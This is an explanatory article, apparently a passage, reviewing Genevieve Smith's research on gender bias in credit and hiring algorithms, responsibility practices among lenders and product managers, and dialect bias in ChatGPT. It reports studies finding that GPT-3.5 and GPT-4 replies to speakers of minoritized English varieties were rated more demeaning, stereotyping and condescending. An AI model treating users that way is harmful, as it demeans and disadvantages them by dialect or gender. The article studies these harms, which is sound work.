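# Genevieve Smith on responsible AI, gender and dialect bias, and open-source generative AI

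## Who Genevieve Smith is and how she explains gender bias in AI

Genevieve Smith is a social scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects inequality, especially between women and men. She came to the subject from international development. Her staff profile at the Clayman Institute for Gender Research, *Genevieve Smith*, lists over a decade of work on women's economic empowerment and inclusive technology at UN Women, the UN Foundation and the International Center for Research on Women. She then became associate director of the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

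At Berkeley she also founded the Responsible AI Initiative, part of the university's AI research lab, and served as interim co-director of its AI Policy Hub. She held a fellowship in responsible AI at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. In September 2025 she completed a doctorate at Oxford on AI and gender in low- and middle-income countries, which included research on lending apps, and she has a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford's Clayman Institute until 2027. In her Stanford University biography, *Genevieve Smith*, she places herself in development studies and in science and technology studies, a field that treats technologies as the outcome of social choices. Her work reflects that training, as she tends to respond to a skewed result by asking who made the decisions behind it.

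Much of Smith's work falls under responsible AI, which means developing, deploying and governing AI in line with stated values such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. She uses "bias" to mean a systematic pattern in a system's data, design or use that disadvantages a social group, whereas statisticians use the word for any systematic error. She and her colleague Ishita Rustagi helped build a public list of cases, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which counts a system as biased if its outputs are incorrect for certain populations, discriminatory towards them, or both. Under the second criterion, a credit model that predicted repayment equally well for women and men could still count as biased if it gave women less credit based on records that past discrimination had shaped.

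Such records often act as proxies, which are measurable variables that stand in for something else, such as years of credit history for reliability. A proxy may also carry information about gender or race.

### The credit card

In 2019 Smith and her husband applied for the same credit card. They had the same income, expenses and debt, and her credit score was slightly better than his. The company set her limit at almost half of his. *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist*, which Smith and Rustagi published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in March 2021, opens with this story. They pair it with a better-known one about the Apple Card, where a husband's credit line was 20 times his wife's.

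One case like this isn't enough to establish the cause. The lender may have used inputs that the couple never compared, and nobody outside the company could rerun the application with only the applicant's gender changed. New York's financial regulator examined Apple Card underwriting data for roughly 400,000 New Yorkers and, as Banking Dive reported, found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar outcomes, but it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Smith and Rustagi published in the same month as the regulator, and their account of the Apple Card case does not include the finding about similar outcomes.

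The finding concerns a different card from Smith's. It also does not refute her larger argument, because the regulator compared people with similar credit characteristics, while Smith and Rustagi object largely to how those characteristics came to differ between women and men.

### Four places where bias gets in

Smith and Rustagi start from the claim that AI systems are biased because people make them. They then go through the stages of development, beginning with the people who build the systems. Women made up 22 per cent of professionals in AI and data science and more often held lower-status jobs, so men made most of the decisions. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because a mostly male workforce doesn't show that any particular product is biased. Their only support is one study in which demographically diverse groups did better at reducing algorithmic bias.

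They have more evidence about the data. Some 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone, and in low- and middle-income countries women were 20 per cent less likely to own a smartphone, so datasets built from phone use include fewer women. Medical researchers long took the male body as the standard. In principle, more data would fill both gaps. The credit industry has a different problem. Lenders once used gender and marital status to judge creditworthiness, and by the time they stopped, women had shorter formal financial histories. Credit records now cover women well but still reflect that earlier treatment.

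In the next step, labelling, most demographic data gets only two gender labels, female and male, so a system trained on it cannot represent anyone who is neither.

Finally, developers choose the training data and the variables. A model trained on past credit limits will repeat the pattern of lower limits for women. Researchers in the Gender Shades project found a similar failure in commercial facial-recognition systems, which misclassified darker-skinned women 35 per cent of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8 per cent of the time. They traced the failure to unrepresentative image collections.

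Deleting the gender column from a dataset does not eliminate gender bias if other variables reveal gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes newer evidence from a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations, assigning a gender at random in each prompt. After they removed the direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81 per cent accuracy. That figure reflects how language models write résumés, and those written by real applicants might reveal more or less about gender.

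### Gild

Smith and Rustagi's fullest example of a bad variable comes from Gild, which helped employers rank candidates for programming jobs. Besides résumés, Gild used what it called social data, including the time people spent sharing and developing code on platforms such as GitHub, as a proxy for how integral a candidate was to the digital community. Smith and Rustagi reason that women do more unpaid care, so they have less time to spend online, produce less of this data, and rank lower. They add that some women adopt male identities online to avoid harassment.

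The free-time step has good support from a study unrelated to Gild. In *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Women's Contribution to Public Code*, Casanueva, Rossi and colleagues (2024) used an archive of 3.8 billion commits (saved changes to code) to compare how women's and men's activity shifted as countries tightened or loosened pandemic rules. Moving from no restrictions to 75 per cent of the maximum widened the gap between men and women by around 28 per cent. The effect was largest among people who had only ever coded outside working hours. Under the strictest rules, women in that group lost 66 per cent of their average weekly commits relative to comparable men. Among people who had coded only during working hours, they found no significant difference. They suggest lost spare time, with schools closed and children at home, as one possible explanation, and it is hard to think of one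 that fits the pattern better.

Less activity need not mean less skill, either. Trinkenreich, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Women's Participation in Open Source Software*, reviewed 51 studies and found that women wrote less than 5 per cent of pull requests, or proposed code changes. Maintainers accepted women's pull requests at similar or higher rates than men's. An employer who counts volume will underrate skilled people who contribute less. The review also confirms that some women hide their gender behind neutral aliases, though an alias would lower an applicant's score only if Gild's software failed to match the account to her.

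The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that Gild's algorithm actually ranked women lower, or by how much. GitHub activity was one of many inputs. Knowledge at Wharton's *mind your social presence big data recruiting has arrived* puts the number of larger variables at around 300, and according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Gild Says Algorithms Can Lift People Out Of Poverty*, the software also evaluated the code people had written, which might have offset a low count of hours. Caroline Criado Perez, in a passage from her book *Invisible Women* quoted in RSM's *How Algorithms Discriminate Against Women* (2020), called the problem a "potential bias" that outsiders knew of only because one of Gild's creators had mentioned it. Smith and Rustagi write that the algorithm was "systematically ranking female candidates lower", but they give no scores for women and men to support this.

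Gild is also an awkward example for the point about who builds the system. Its chief scientist, Vivienne Ming, was a woman who had noticed people treating her differently after her gender transition, and she promoted data-driven hiring as a way to eliminate human bias. If the software did penalise women, her presence and good intentions were not enough to prevent it.

### The count of 133 systems

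Smith and Rustagi counted such cases to show that they are more than anecdotes. Of the roughly 133 biased systems they had collected, dating from 1988 onwards, 59 (44 per cent) showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias.

The 44 per cent is the share of systems with gender bias among 133 AI systems that were listed because somebody had already documented bias in them, so it can't show how common gender bias is in AI generally. UN News (2026) misread it as evidence that the problem is widespread, describing "a study of 133 AI systems". UN Women's *artificial intelligence and gender equality* presents the sample the same way, and Donzel's *44% of AIs contain gender bias* (2026) makes the mistake in its title. Similarly, if 59 of 133 patients in a fracture clinic have a broken leg, we can't infer how many people in the town do. To estimate how common gender bias is, researchers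 would have to select AI systems without regard to whether they are biased, then test them all. Even among biased systems, the 44 per cent may not hold, because it depends on what journalists and academics chose to investigate and on what the collectors found.

Smith and Rustagi also sort the harms into six kinds and give a percentage for each, presented as a share of the 59 gender-biased systems. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one system can do several kinds of harm, but they cannot be shares of 59 systems.

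| Kind of impact | Printed share | Nearest whole number out of 59 | Whole number out of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality of service | 70% | 41 (69.5%) | 82 (70.1%) |
| Unfair allocation of resources, information and opportunities | 61.5% | 36 (61.0%) | 72 (61.5%) |
| Reinforcement of stereotypes | 28.2% | 17 (28.8%) | 33 (28.2%) |
| Detriment to physical safety | 18.8% | 11 (18.6%) | 22 (18.8%) |
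| Derogatory treatment or erasure | 6.84% | 4 (6.78%) | 8 (6.84%) |
| Health hazards | 3.42% | 2 (3.39%) | 4 (3.42%) |

No whole number of systems out of 59 gives 61.5, 28.2, 18.8, 6.84 or 3.42 per cent. All five percentages fit a base of 117, the smallest that can produce 3.42. The article contains no group of 117 systems, so there is no basis for repeating these percentages as shares of gender-biased systems.

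The examples for the categories also vary in strength. Voice recognition that works worse for women is a clear case of lower quality of service. The example given for health hazards is software that struggles to detect melanoma in Black people, a racial failure that affects women only because some of the patients are Black women.

Controlled experiments can better estimate how often bias occurs than a list of reported cases can, at least for the models and tasks they cover. Bot Mutiny reports that in the résumé study, the average gap between men's and women's screening scores was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) covers a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, which found that the same job candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender.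 These results support Smith and Rustagi's view that the problem is real, but suggest that a single headline percentage is the wrong way to describe it.

### Does the algorithm only mirror society?

Castro and Laxton raised an older objection to this line of argument in Real Clear Technology in 2015. They were responding to a Carnegie Mellon study in which an advert for high-paying executive coaching went to men nearly six times as often as to women. They argued that the skew could have many explanations other than a sexist algorithm, and that the software reflected disparities in real behaviour. In their view, society needs fixing and blaming software distracts from that. They also thought algorithms could reduce human bias in hiring.

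Smith and Rustagi accept much of this, and their credit example depends on the data accurately recording an unequal world. But they argue that a lender that sets next year's limits from last year's pattern is making a new decision about a real applicant, and could have chosen other data or variables. They also argue that a system can add to the inequality it copies. Translation software that turns "the doctor" into *el doctor* and "the nurse" into *la enfermera* adds more such text to the data that later systems learn from. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this feedback loop as one of its four mechanisms of bias.

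The first half of that answer seems right, and it doesn't depend on the second. Whether a loop makes bias worse over time is an empirical question, and the translation example shows only that software repeats a stereotype. The occupational pattern in the résumé study looks a lot like a mirror, but that doesn't help a woman whom the software marks down for a job in a male-dominated field.

### What Smith and Rustagi want leaders to do

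Smith's centre at Haas had already addressed business leaders in a 2020 playbook, *Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. According to its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the playbook first makes a commercial case that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and that biased systems put some of that at risk, along with companies' reputations. It recommends that leaders understand where bias comes from before they try to reduce it, and then address obstacles within the firm, across the industry and in society. These include a lack of accountability and domain knowledge, missing regulation and practical guidance, models that nobody can inspect, and outdated training for data scientists. Managers can use the list of biased systems, a companion to the playbook, to look up cases from their own industry.

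The 2021 article makes more specific recommendations. Companies should diversify the teams that build and manage AI, document what is in their datasets and models, audit algorithms with gender experts, involve marginalised people in development, and put women on their AI ethics boards. Charities and other organisations that use AI should check systems for gender bias before adopting them, including those meant to do good, which escape scrutiny most easily according to the article.

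Nearly all of this advice concerns process, and apart from the one study on diverse groups, it comes with no evidence that firms which follow it end up with less biased products. Some items would clearly do more than others. Gild could have documented its GitHub data in full and still missed the problem, because the data didn't show what women were doing when they weren't on GitHub. Somebody had to know to ask about that, which is the best argument for involving gender experts.

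## Who takes responsibility in lending firms and product teams

Smith and Rustagi had to judge companies like Gild from the outside. For two later studies, Smith and her colleagues interviewed 25 insiders per study. One study covers firms that lend through phone apps. The other covers product managers who work with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. In both, interviewees often knew that something could go wrong but thought someone else was responsible for dealing with it.

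### How a phone becomes a credit score

In *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) studied firms that lend to people in low- and middle-income countries, many of whom have no credit history. She invited over 160 leaders, data scientists and investors to talk, and spoke with 25 of them between August 2023 and February 2024. Most of the 25 were men, and most worked in the United States. Smith gives them all pseudonyms.

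Lenders in this market can't rely on the kind of long credit records that the company behind Smith's own credit card could use. Instead, an app asks permission to read data on the applicant's phone, and a machine-learning model turns the data into a score. Interviewees said the score estimates both ability and willingness to repay. Ability depends on monthly income and spending and on how steady the applicant's work is, which a model can partly estimate from text messages about payments. Willingness is closer to character, and firms judge it by looking for gambling apps, counting loan apps and sometimes using psychological tests. "Dante", whose company builds models for lenders around the world, said that customers with more than 12 finance apps were over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. He also said that people who took a lot of selfies repaid worse, but he didn't try to explain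 either pattern.

Several firms find such patterns by handing out small loans more or less at random and seeing who pays them back. A model trained on these results doesn't copy loan officers' prejudices, as it could if it learned from past lending decisions. But its data still come from a society in which women earn less and hold fewer formal jobs, and cover only people who applied.

### Gender-blind models

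When Smith asked about bias, interviewees usually answered that their models were gender-blind, meaning that the applicant's gender isn't an input. "Sarah", who helps lead a lender in East Africa, said this gave everyone "a very level playing field". Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), who spent nine months studying credit scoring in Nairobi, also note that people often present it as neutral and objective.

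Yet several of Smith's interviewees accepted that a model can infer gender from other inputs, such as income and type of job. "Kumar", who works for an Indian lender, thought that housewives would probably qualify for smaller loans, although nobody had told the model to treat women differently. The data on a woman's phone may also understate her means if her husband manages the household's money on his phone.

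Smith only partly explains how women could fare worse than men under these models. Her interviewees also agreed that women repay better than men, so a model that could infer gender and aimed only to predict repayment should learn this and raise women's scores. If women still fare worse, either the model infers gender badly or something other than predicted repayment is holding them back.

Smith's best candidate explanation is profit. People at two large firms told her they estimate a customer's "lifetime value", the expected revenue from interest, fees and repeat loans minus costs. A customer who borrows a lot and pays late fees may be worth more than one who borrows a little and pays on time. Smith has no data showing that this happened at either firm, but she cites a study of a Chinese lending platform where machine learning led to higher interest rates for women because they were less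 sensitive to price, even though they were no riskier.

### The estimates, and what better repayment can show

Interviewees at two Indian firms estimated that women made up 20 to 25 per cent of borrowers at one and 30 per cent at the other. The estimates were about 35 per cent for a lender in Kenya and close to half for Mexico and the Philippines. Smith points out that the gap is wider in countries with more gender inequality. Four countries are too few to establish that, and the pattern also follows differences in women's access to phones and the internet. Lower access would reduce the number of women applying before any algorithm assessed them.

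These figures are rough. Smith asked for data at the end of every interview, but no firm supplied raw numbers. "Amir", who gave the estimate of 20 to 25 per cent, also told her that his firm didn't collect gender, so it is unclear how he arrived at the figure. Interviewees said women also got smaller loans, but not whether the firms offered women less or women chose to borrow less.

Smith argues that because women repay better and still get fewer and smaller loans, the market is inefficient and may be discriminating against them. Average repayment alone doesn't show this, because women can repay better on average even when a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Two women pass, with chances of 85 and 95 per cent, and so do two men, with chances of 80 and 90. The women average 90 per cent and the men 85.

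To find out whether women faced a stricter bar, Smith would have to check whether women who barely qualified for a loan repaid more often than men who barely qualified. She would also have to compare loans of the same size, since small loans are easier to repay. Her interviewees believed that women repaid better whatever the size, but she had no repayment records to check this against.

The lenders could run a simpler test themselves, provided they can find out which borrowers are women. If women repay more often than men with the same score and loan, the score underrates women.

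A lender that holds men and women to the same standard could also under-serve women. Sarah described homes with two phones, where the husband keeps the smartphone and his wife gets the basic one. A woman with only a basic phone may never apply. One East African firm had started offering credit assessment on basic phones to reach more women, which suggests that lenders can improve access even if they didn't cause the problem.

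### Encoded gender norms

Smith calls the wider pattern encoded gender norms, meaning existing gender inequalities that an AI system reproduces because its designers did not attend to them. Kumar's housewives, for example, get lower loan limits because of a norm about who does paid work, even though the firm can truthfully say that it never looked at gender.

The interviews support this account of how inequality could get into a score. Smith goes further and calls the results self-fulfilling prophecies, which would be true only if low scores helped keep women in the position that led to those scores. One round of interviews with lenders can't establish this. Researchers would need to follow borrowers and rejected applicants for years.

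Her recommendations are more cautious than the theory. She wants lenders to audit results by gender, but she doesn't conclude that they should necessarily include gender in their models. She also wants them to ask whether each input measures what they think it does. For example, a formal job may well matter for a mortgage, but it is a poor guide to whether someone can repay $20.

### What the lenders mean by "fair"

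Smith also used these interviews to study how the firms define fairness. All but one insisted they were fair, though few could say what they were measuring. Some thought leaving out gender was enough. Others pointed to the good they did by lending to people banks ignored. Nobody defined fairness as giving women and men an equal chance of a loan.

"John", a chief executive with training in machine learning, said he would call a model biased if it was consistently wrong about women. He thinks a lower score for women is fair if women in that country have less money and the score correctly predicts what they can repay. He added that lending to people who can't repay harms them, and that credit is therefore a bad tool for correcting social inequality.

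Smith accepts that such loans do harm. She replies that accuracy depends on what a firm chooses to predict, which might be default, late payment or profit. It also depends on the loan's terms. Someone with a low score may get a higher interest rate, default because of it, and so appear to prove the score right.

John's standard seems defensible, but a firm can only know it meets it by checking its errors for women and men separately. Most interviewees gave no sign of having done so. Only one, "Megan", described a fairness metric. Her firm compared its margins across groups of customers, so that no group would bring in more revenue than its risk justified. A lender could still balance its margins this way while turning most women away, because the comparison covers only the loans it makes.

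Money is part of the explanation. Venture capital for financial technology fell 42 per cent in 2023. One researcher told Smith that lenders said they would need more resources to build fairness checks while investors held them to growth targets.

### Borrowers in Kenya

For her 2025 doctoral thesis, also called *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith surveyed 342 users of one Kenyan lender's app in April 2024. Women and men both reported benefits. Self-employed women reported greater impacts, and Smith looked in particular at their hopefulness, their part in financial decisions and their sense of control over money. Women and men still differed in their access to the app and their use of it.

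These results are encouraging for the lender, but the respondents were unusual. Over half had a university degree, compared with 3.5 per cent of Kenyans, and only about 3 per cent of the people invited responded. Women made up 47 per cent of the sample because Smith set out to recruit about as many women as men, so that figure doesn't show their share of the lender's customers. Everyone surveyed already had the app, so the survey missed the women least able to get a loan this way. Since Smith surveyed people only once, she can't tell whether the loans caused the improvements they reported.

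### Two tests with lenders' own data

*In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart* (Kelly, 2022) describes the kind of audit Smith wants. Women's World Banking, the non-profit where Kelly is a research director, worked with the University of Zurich to examine Lendingkart, an Indian company that lends to small businesses. Women were about as likely as men to be approved, their scores were similar, and gender had almost no effect on loan size or interest rate. Women and men repaid equally well. The auditors attributed a slight remaining imbalance to how few women applied.

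The audit covered only one lender, and the organisation that ran it is praising its own partner. It also compared women with men who had similar characteristics, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card, so it can't determine whether those characteristics reflect unfair treatment. Still, it shows that an Indian lender can have few women borrowers without an obvious fault in its scoring.

The other test concerns whether lenders should use gender openly. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues used data from RappiCard Mexico, which offers credit cards to users of a delivery app. They trained one model on women and men together, then one for each gender, and approved anyone whose predicted risk of default was 20 per cent or less. The separate models approved 12.3 per cent of the women whom the pooled model rejected, and rejected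 4.0 per cent of the women it approved. Women's approval rate rose from about 54 to 58 per cent, while men's stayed near 55. The default rate among approved borrowers rose from 9.8 to 10.2 per cent.

Chioda and colleagues compared two ways of using gender, since their pooled model already had access to it. They didn't test a gender-blind model, though they take the result as support for the view that gender-blind rules can backfire. The separate models were also no better at telling risky women from safe ones. They had a 74.0 per cent chance of ranking a woman who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't, against 74.4 per cent for the pooled model. They approved more women, but with slightly more defaults.

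The gender result is also less prominent in the revised paper, forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026), whose abstract no longer mentions gender. The abstract reports that a model built to predict profit earned about as much as one built to predict default. If the same were true of the firms Smith studied, they would lose little by no longer targeting lifetime value, but women would gain only if the two kinds of model chose different borrowers.

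### Product managers and generative AI

The lenders in Smith's interviews were often founders or executives. Product managers rank lower, and they coordinate and set priorities for the engineers and designers who build a product. Earlier researchers who drew on interviews with engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as gatekeepers who could stop an ethically doubtful product or let it through.

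In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) study decoupling, the gap between an organisation's stated principles and its daily practice, and what might close that gap, or "recouple" the two. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada. The paper is in the proceedings of FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

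Many interviewees didn't know what responsible use would involve. "Jae" said that people shipping AI features didn't know what to test or how to think about risk, and others complained that the companies behind the underlying models disclosed too little about them. Some managers, usually at larger firms, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use. "Peter" trusted that colleagues had approved the tools he used. Incentives made the problem worse, since companies promote people for shipping products. In *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Smith reports that only 19 per cent of survey respondents had incentives for responsible use.

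About 80 per cent of respondents nevertheless reported taking at least one step. Easy steps that one person could take were more common. For example, 46.9 per cent considered data privacy, while only 14.2 per cent did adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce bad output.

In the survey, 76.57 per cent of respondents ticked a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge, and 27.39 per cent ticked "None". Respondents could tick any number of challenges, but these two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 12 people must have said both that they faced this challenge and that they faced none. Either some respondents answered carelessly or there is a mistake in the table, so the 76.57 per cent, one of the survey's headline figures, should be treated with caution.

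Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers see themselves as guardrails who uphold standards that senior leaders set, not as gatekeepers. In June 2025 Smith was still calling them "critical decision-making gatekeepers" in a World Economic Forum article about the same interviews and survey, so the new label reflects a different reading of the same data. The new reading may be better, but it relies on how managers describe their own power, which people have reasons to play down when the subject is blame, and nobody observed them making decisions. Smith and colleagues point out that if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their bosses do, it is hard to say where responsibility ends up.

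### "Fourteen times more likely"

Smith and colleagues write in their abstract that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices "up to fourteen times more likely". But that figure comes from an odds ratio of 14.44 for the link between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. The highest odds ratios were 4.42 for leadership commitment and 7.06 for principles.

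An odds ratio of 14.44 also doesn't mean fourteen times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Imagine that 5 per cent of people at firms without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which correspond to a probability of about 43 per cent. That would be 8.6 times as likely, which is still a large difference. (The 5 per cent is invented, and a higher starting point would make the multiple smaller.)

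The policy may not cause the testing. Smith and colleagues suggest that a company that takes AI risk seriously may write a policy and set up a testing team at the same time. Respondents also reported both their employer's policies and their own behaviour, so someone keen to make a good impression could inflate both. Only about 43 respondents did any adversarial testing, so the exact size of the ratio is uncertain.

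Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the call for interviewees. There is no obvious sign of a sponsor's influence, since the findings are unflattering to the industry and the paper suggests that regulation may be necessary. It would still be good for someone without that funding to repeat the survey, preferably with more product managers, who made up only about half of the respondents.

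### The 2025 playbook

Smith's team turned the research into a playbook on the responsible use of generative AI, which they tested with product managers at Google and elsewhere. It advises leaders to commit publicly to principles, back them with policies and training, make clear who is responsible for what, and reward responsible work. It advises product managers to do quick "gut checks" for risks, choose and document models carefully, run audits and adversarial tests, and keep a record of responsible decisions for their performance reviews.

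The advice about incentives and clear roles looks the most useful, because it addresses the reasons managers gave for doing nothing. A gut check won't help much if, as Jae said, people don't know what harm to look for. Audits and adversarial testing could find problems that a manager hadn't thought of, but they need staff and time, which the study suggests product managers seldom get unless somebody above them pays for them.

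## Dialect bias in ChatGPT

In 2024, Smith and five colleagues at Berkeley examined whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their dialect of English. A product manager who writes Standard American English could use a chatbot for years without noticing this problem. Five of the six, including Smith, share credit for designing and conducting the study, so the findings are not hers alone.

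### What makes English "standard"

A language variety is a form of a language that a group of people share, with its own vocabulary, grammar and sometimes spelling. The English of American newsreaders is a variety, and so is Indian English, in which someone might say "Mohan is having two houses".

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) put "standard" in quotation marks because no community speaks the standard form. It is an idealised version of the language, modelled on writing, and its prestige comes from the people associated with it. They use the word for Standard American and Standard British English, and call the other eight varieties they tested "minoritized". This term refers to status rather than numbers, since India has far more people than Britain.

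The study builds on an idea from *Linguistic justice as a framework* (2022), in which Nee, Smith, Sheares and Rustagi argued that people should have equitable access to social and political life whatever language they use. *Hey Siri, can you hear me now?* (Nee, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a summary of that paper, describes two ways language software can hinder this access. It may work badly for people whose language variety is rare in its training data. It may also infer someone's race or gender from how they write, which is called linguistic profiling, and a company may then use the inference to decide what to offer them.

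They propose nine actions, such as having people who know a language variety label the data in it. The framework fits court transcripts and job interviews well, because a misunderstanding there can seriously harm someone. Its implications are less clear for a chatbot that understands a message but sounds condescending, and much of the 2024 study is about tone.

### What GPT-3.5 kept and dropped

For their first experiment, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, about 50 informal messages in each variety and told it to reply as the recipient. They chose ten distinctive features per variety from linguists' descriptions. Two reviewers then counted these features in the messages and in the replies. (The half in the table comes from averaging the two counts.)

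| Variety | Source of messages | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Reddit posts | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | Reddit posts | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | Letters | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | Letters | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan | Letters | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irish | Letters | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| African American | Tweets | 63 | 2 | 3% |
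| Scottish | Letters | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| Jamaican | Letters | 51 | 1 | 2% |

African American English can leave out the verb "to be", as in "You cool". The reviewers counted this about 16 times in the messages and never in the replies. The dialect features that appeared in the replies were mostly words, often repeated from the message.

The table shows that GPT-3.5 answers in standard English, but it exaggerates how much more the model adapts to writers of standard English. The ten features for Standard American English include "is" in "The dog is barking" and the "-s" in "she eats". Almost any reply in standard English will contain these, whatever dialect the user writes in. Most of the British features that the model retained are also normal in American English.

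Comparing only vocabulary is fairer. By the study's counts, the replies had about half as many distinctively British words as the messages. The equivalent share was 28 per cent for Indian English, 26 per cent for Kenyan and 5 per cent for Scottish. British English is still ahead, but its lead over Indian and Kenyan English is much smaller than when the figures are 72 per cent for British, 16 for Indian and 10 for Kenyan.

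British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the Standard British messages and about 5 per cent of the replies to them, while American spelling rose from 4 to 33 per cent. In Indian English, British spelling fell from 59 per cent of messages to 9 per cent of replies. The team overstates this change in its blog post, also called *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024), which says that replies "almost universally revert to American spelling". Most replies to Indian and British writers contained no words that are spelled differently in British and American English.

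Among the minoritized varieties, retention rose with the number of possible speakers, which Fleisig and colleagues estimated from national populations. They suggest that the model was trained on more text in the larger varieties, though they had no data on its training. The pattern doesn't seem to come from mixing letters with tweets and texts, because retention in the five varieties drawn from the same international collection of letters follows the exact order of their populations, from India down to Jamaica. African American English fits less well, since its retention was lower than that of Irish English though it has many more possible speakers.

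### Should a chatbot reply in dialect?

Low retention of dialect features is a harm only if people want replies in their own grammar, and there is now evidence that many don't. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists which features of their dialects an AI model should use. The linguists rejected up to 90 per cent of the grammatical features in a standard reference database, depending on the dialect. Native speakers of six varieties then compared replies containing only the approved features with replies that used the dialect as freely as a person might. They preferred the restrained version in about 81 per cent of pairs and the fuller one in 4 per cent. The restrained replies still used local spelling and words, such as "hot press" for an Irish linen closet. So GPT-3.5's switch to American spelling looks like a failing, but many users may prefer replies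 without grammar like "You cool".

In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024; final version 2026), Smith, Fleisig and colleagues also conclude that there is no single correct behaviour. A chatbot that always uses standard English reinforces the belief that other varieties are inferior, but one that imitates those varieties may produce caricatures or help outsiders pose as members of a community. Smith and her colleagues object that a few companies currently make this choice for everyone, and they want developers to test for harms by language variety and publish the results.

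Letting users choose how a chatbot writes to them would avoid much of this dilemma. But it would not stop the chatbot from misunderstanding or patronising them, which the second experiment tried to measure.

### How native speakers rated the replies

Fleisig and colleagues recruited an average of about 14 native speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read twelve messages and the reply to each. Six replies came from GPT-3.5 with no instruction about style, three from GPT-3.5 told to match the sender's dialect and tone, and three from GPT-4 with the same instruction. Together, the raters judged 879 examples on nine qualities, using five-point scales.

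When GPT-3.5 was given no instruction about style, raters found its replies to minoritized varieties of English 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to standard varieties. They also rated its comprehension of messages in minoritized varieties 9 per cent lower. Replies to Indian and Jamaican English seemed the most demeaning.

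These percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that 25 per cent of replies were demeaning. Suppose replies to standard varieties averaged 1.6 for demeaning content and the others averaged 2.0. That would be a gap of 25 per cent, although both averages would be well below 3, which the survey labelled "somewhat". The size of the percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the averages would be 0.6 and 1.0 and the gap would be 67 per cent. (The averages are invented.)

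Smith and colleagues give slightly different gaps of 22, 16, 12 and 10 per cent in their paper on standard language ideology. These figures appear to come from an early preprint, before the team removed 14 raters who lacked enough experience of the variety, so the published figures are better.

Some results did not show bias against minoritized varieties. Replies to African American English were no more stereotyping than replies to standard varieties, which surprised the researchers. They wondered whether OpenAI had worked on that variety in particular, but had no evidence of this. Raters also found replies to most minoritized varieties more respectful, by 10 per cent on average. The researchers suggest that raters may have taken formal, standard English as a sign of respect, which would explain why they rated the same replies as more condescending too.

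The written comments were mixed too. A Nigerian English speaker was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated local English "slightly cringeworthy".

### Did GPT-4 make things worse?

Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer raised its stereotyping rating by 10 per cent for minoritized varieties and lowered comprehension by 6 per cent. Given the same instruction, GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 and seemed warmer and friendlier, but its stereotyping rating was 18 per cent higher overall.

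That figure combines a rise of 14 per cent for minoritized varieties with one of 39 per cent for standard varieties. The gap between them narrowed because replies to standard varieties worsened more. For example, if GPT-3.5's imitations had averaged 1.5 for standard varieties and 1.9 for minoritized ones (again, invented numbers), GPT-4's would average about 2.1 and 2.2. The 39 per cent is also imprecise because it comes from only about 85 ratings, with three GPT-4 replies per rater and around 14 raters per variety.

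Fleisig and colleagues write in the blog post that larger, newer models don't automatically solve dialect discrimination and "might make it worse". The study supports the first claim. The second is true of stereotyping if it means that GPT-4's imitations of minoritized writers were more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's. But if discrimination means treating some groups worse than others, GPT-4 discriminated less on this measure, though not in a way anyone would want. The team tested GPT-4 only with instructions to imitate the writer, so the study can't show how it normally treated anyone.

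The result was an 18 per cent rise in an average rating, and it included the standard varieties. Abdullah and Orji (2026) overlook both details in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, where they describe the result as an 18 percentage point increase in stereotyping.

### Different raters, different messages

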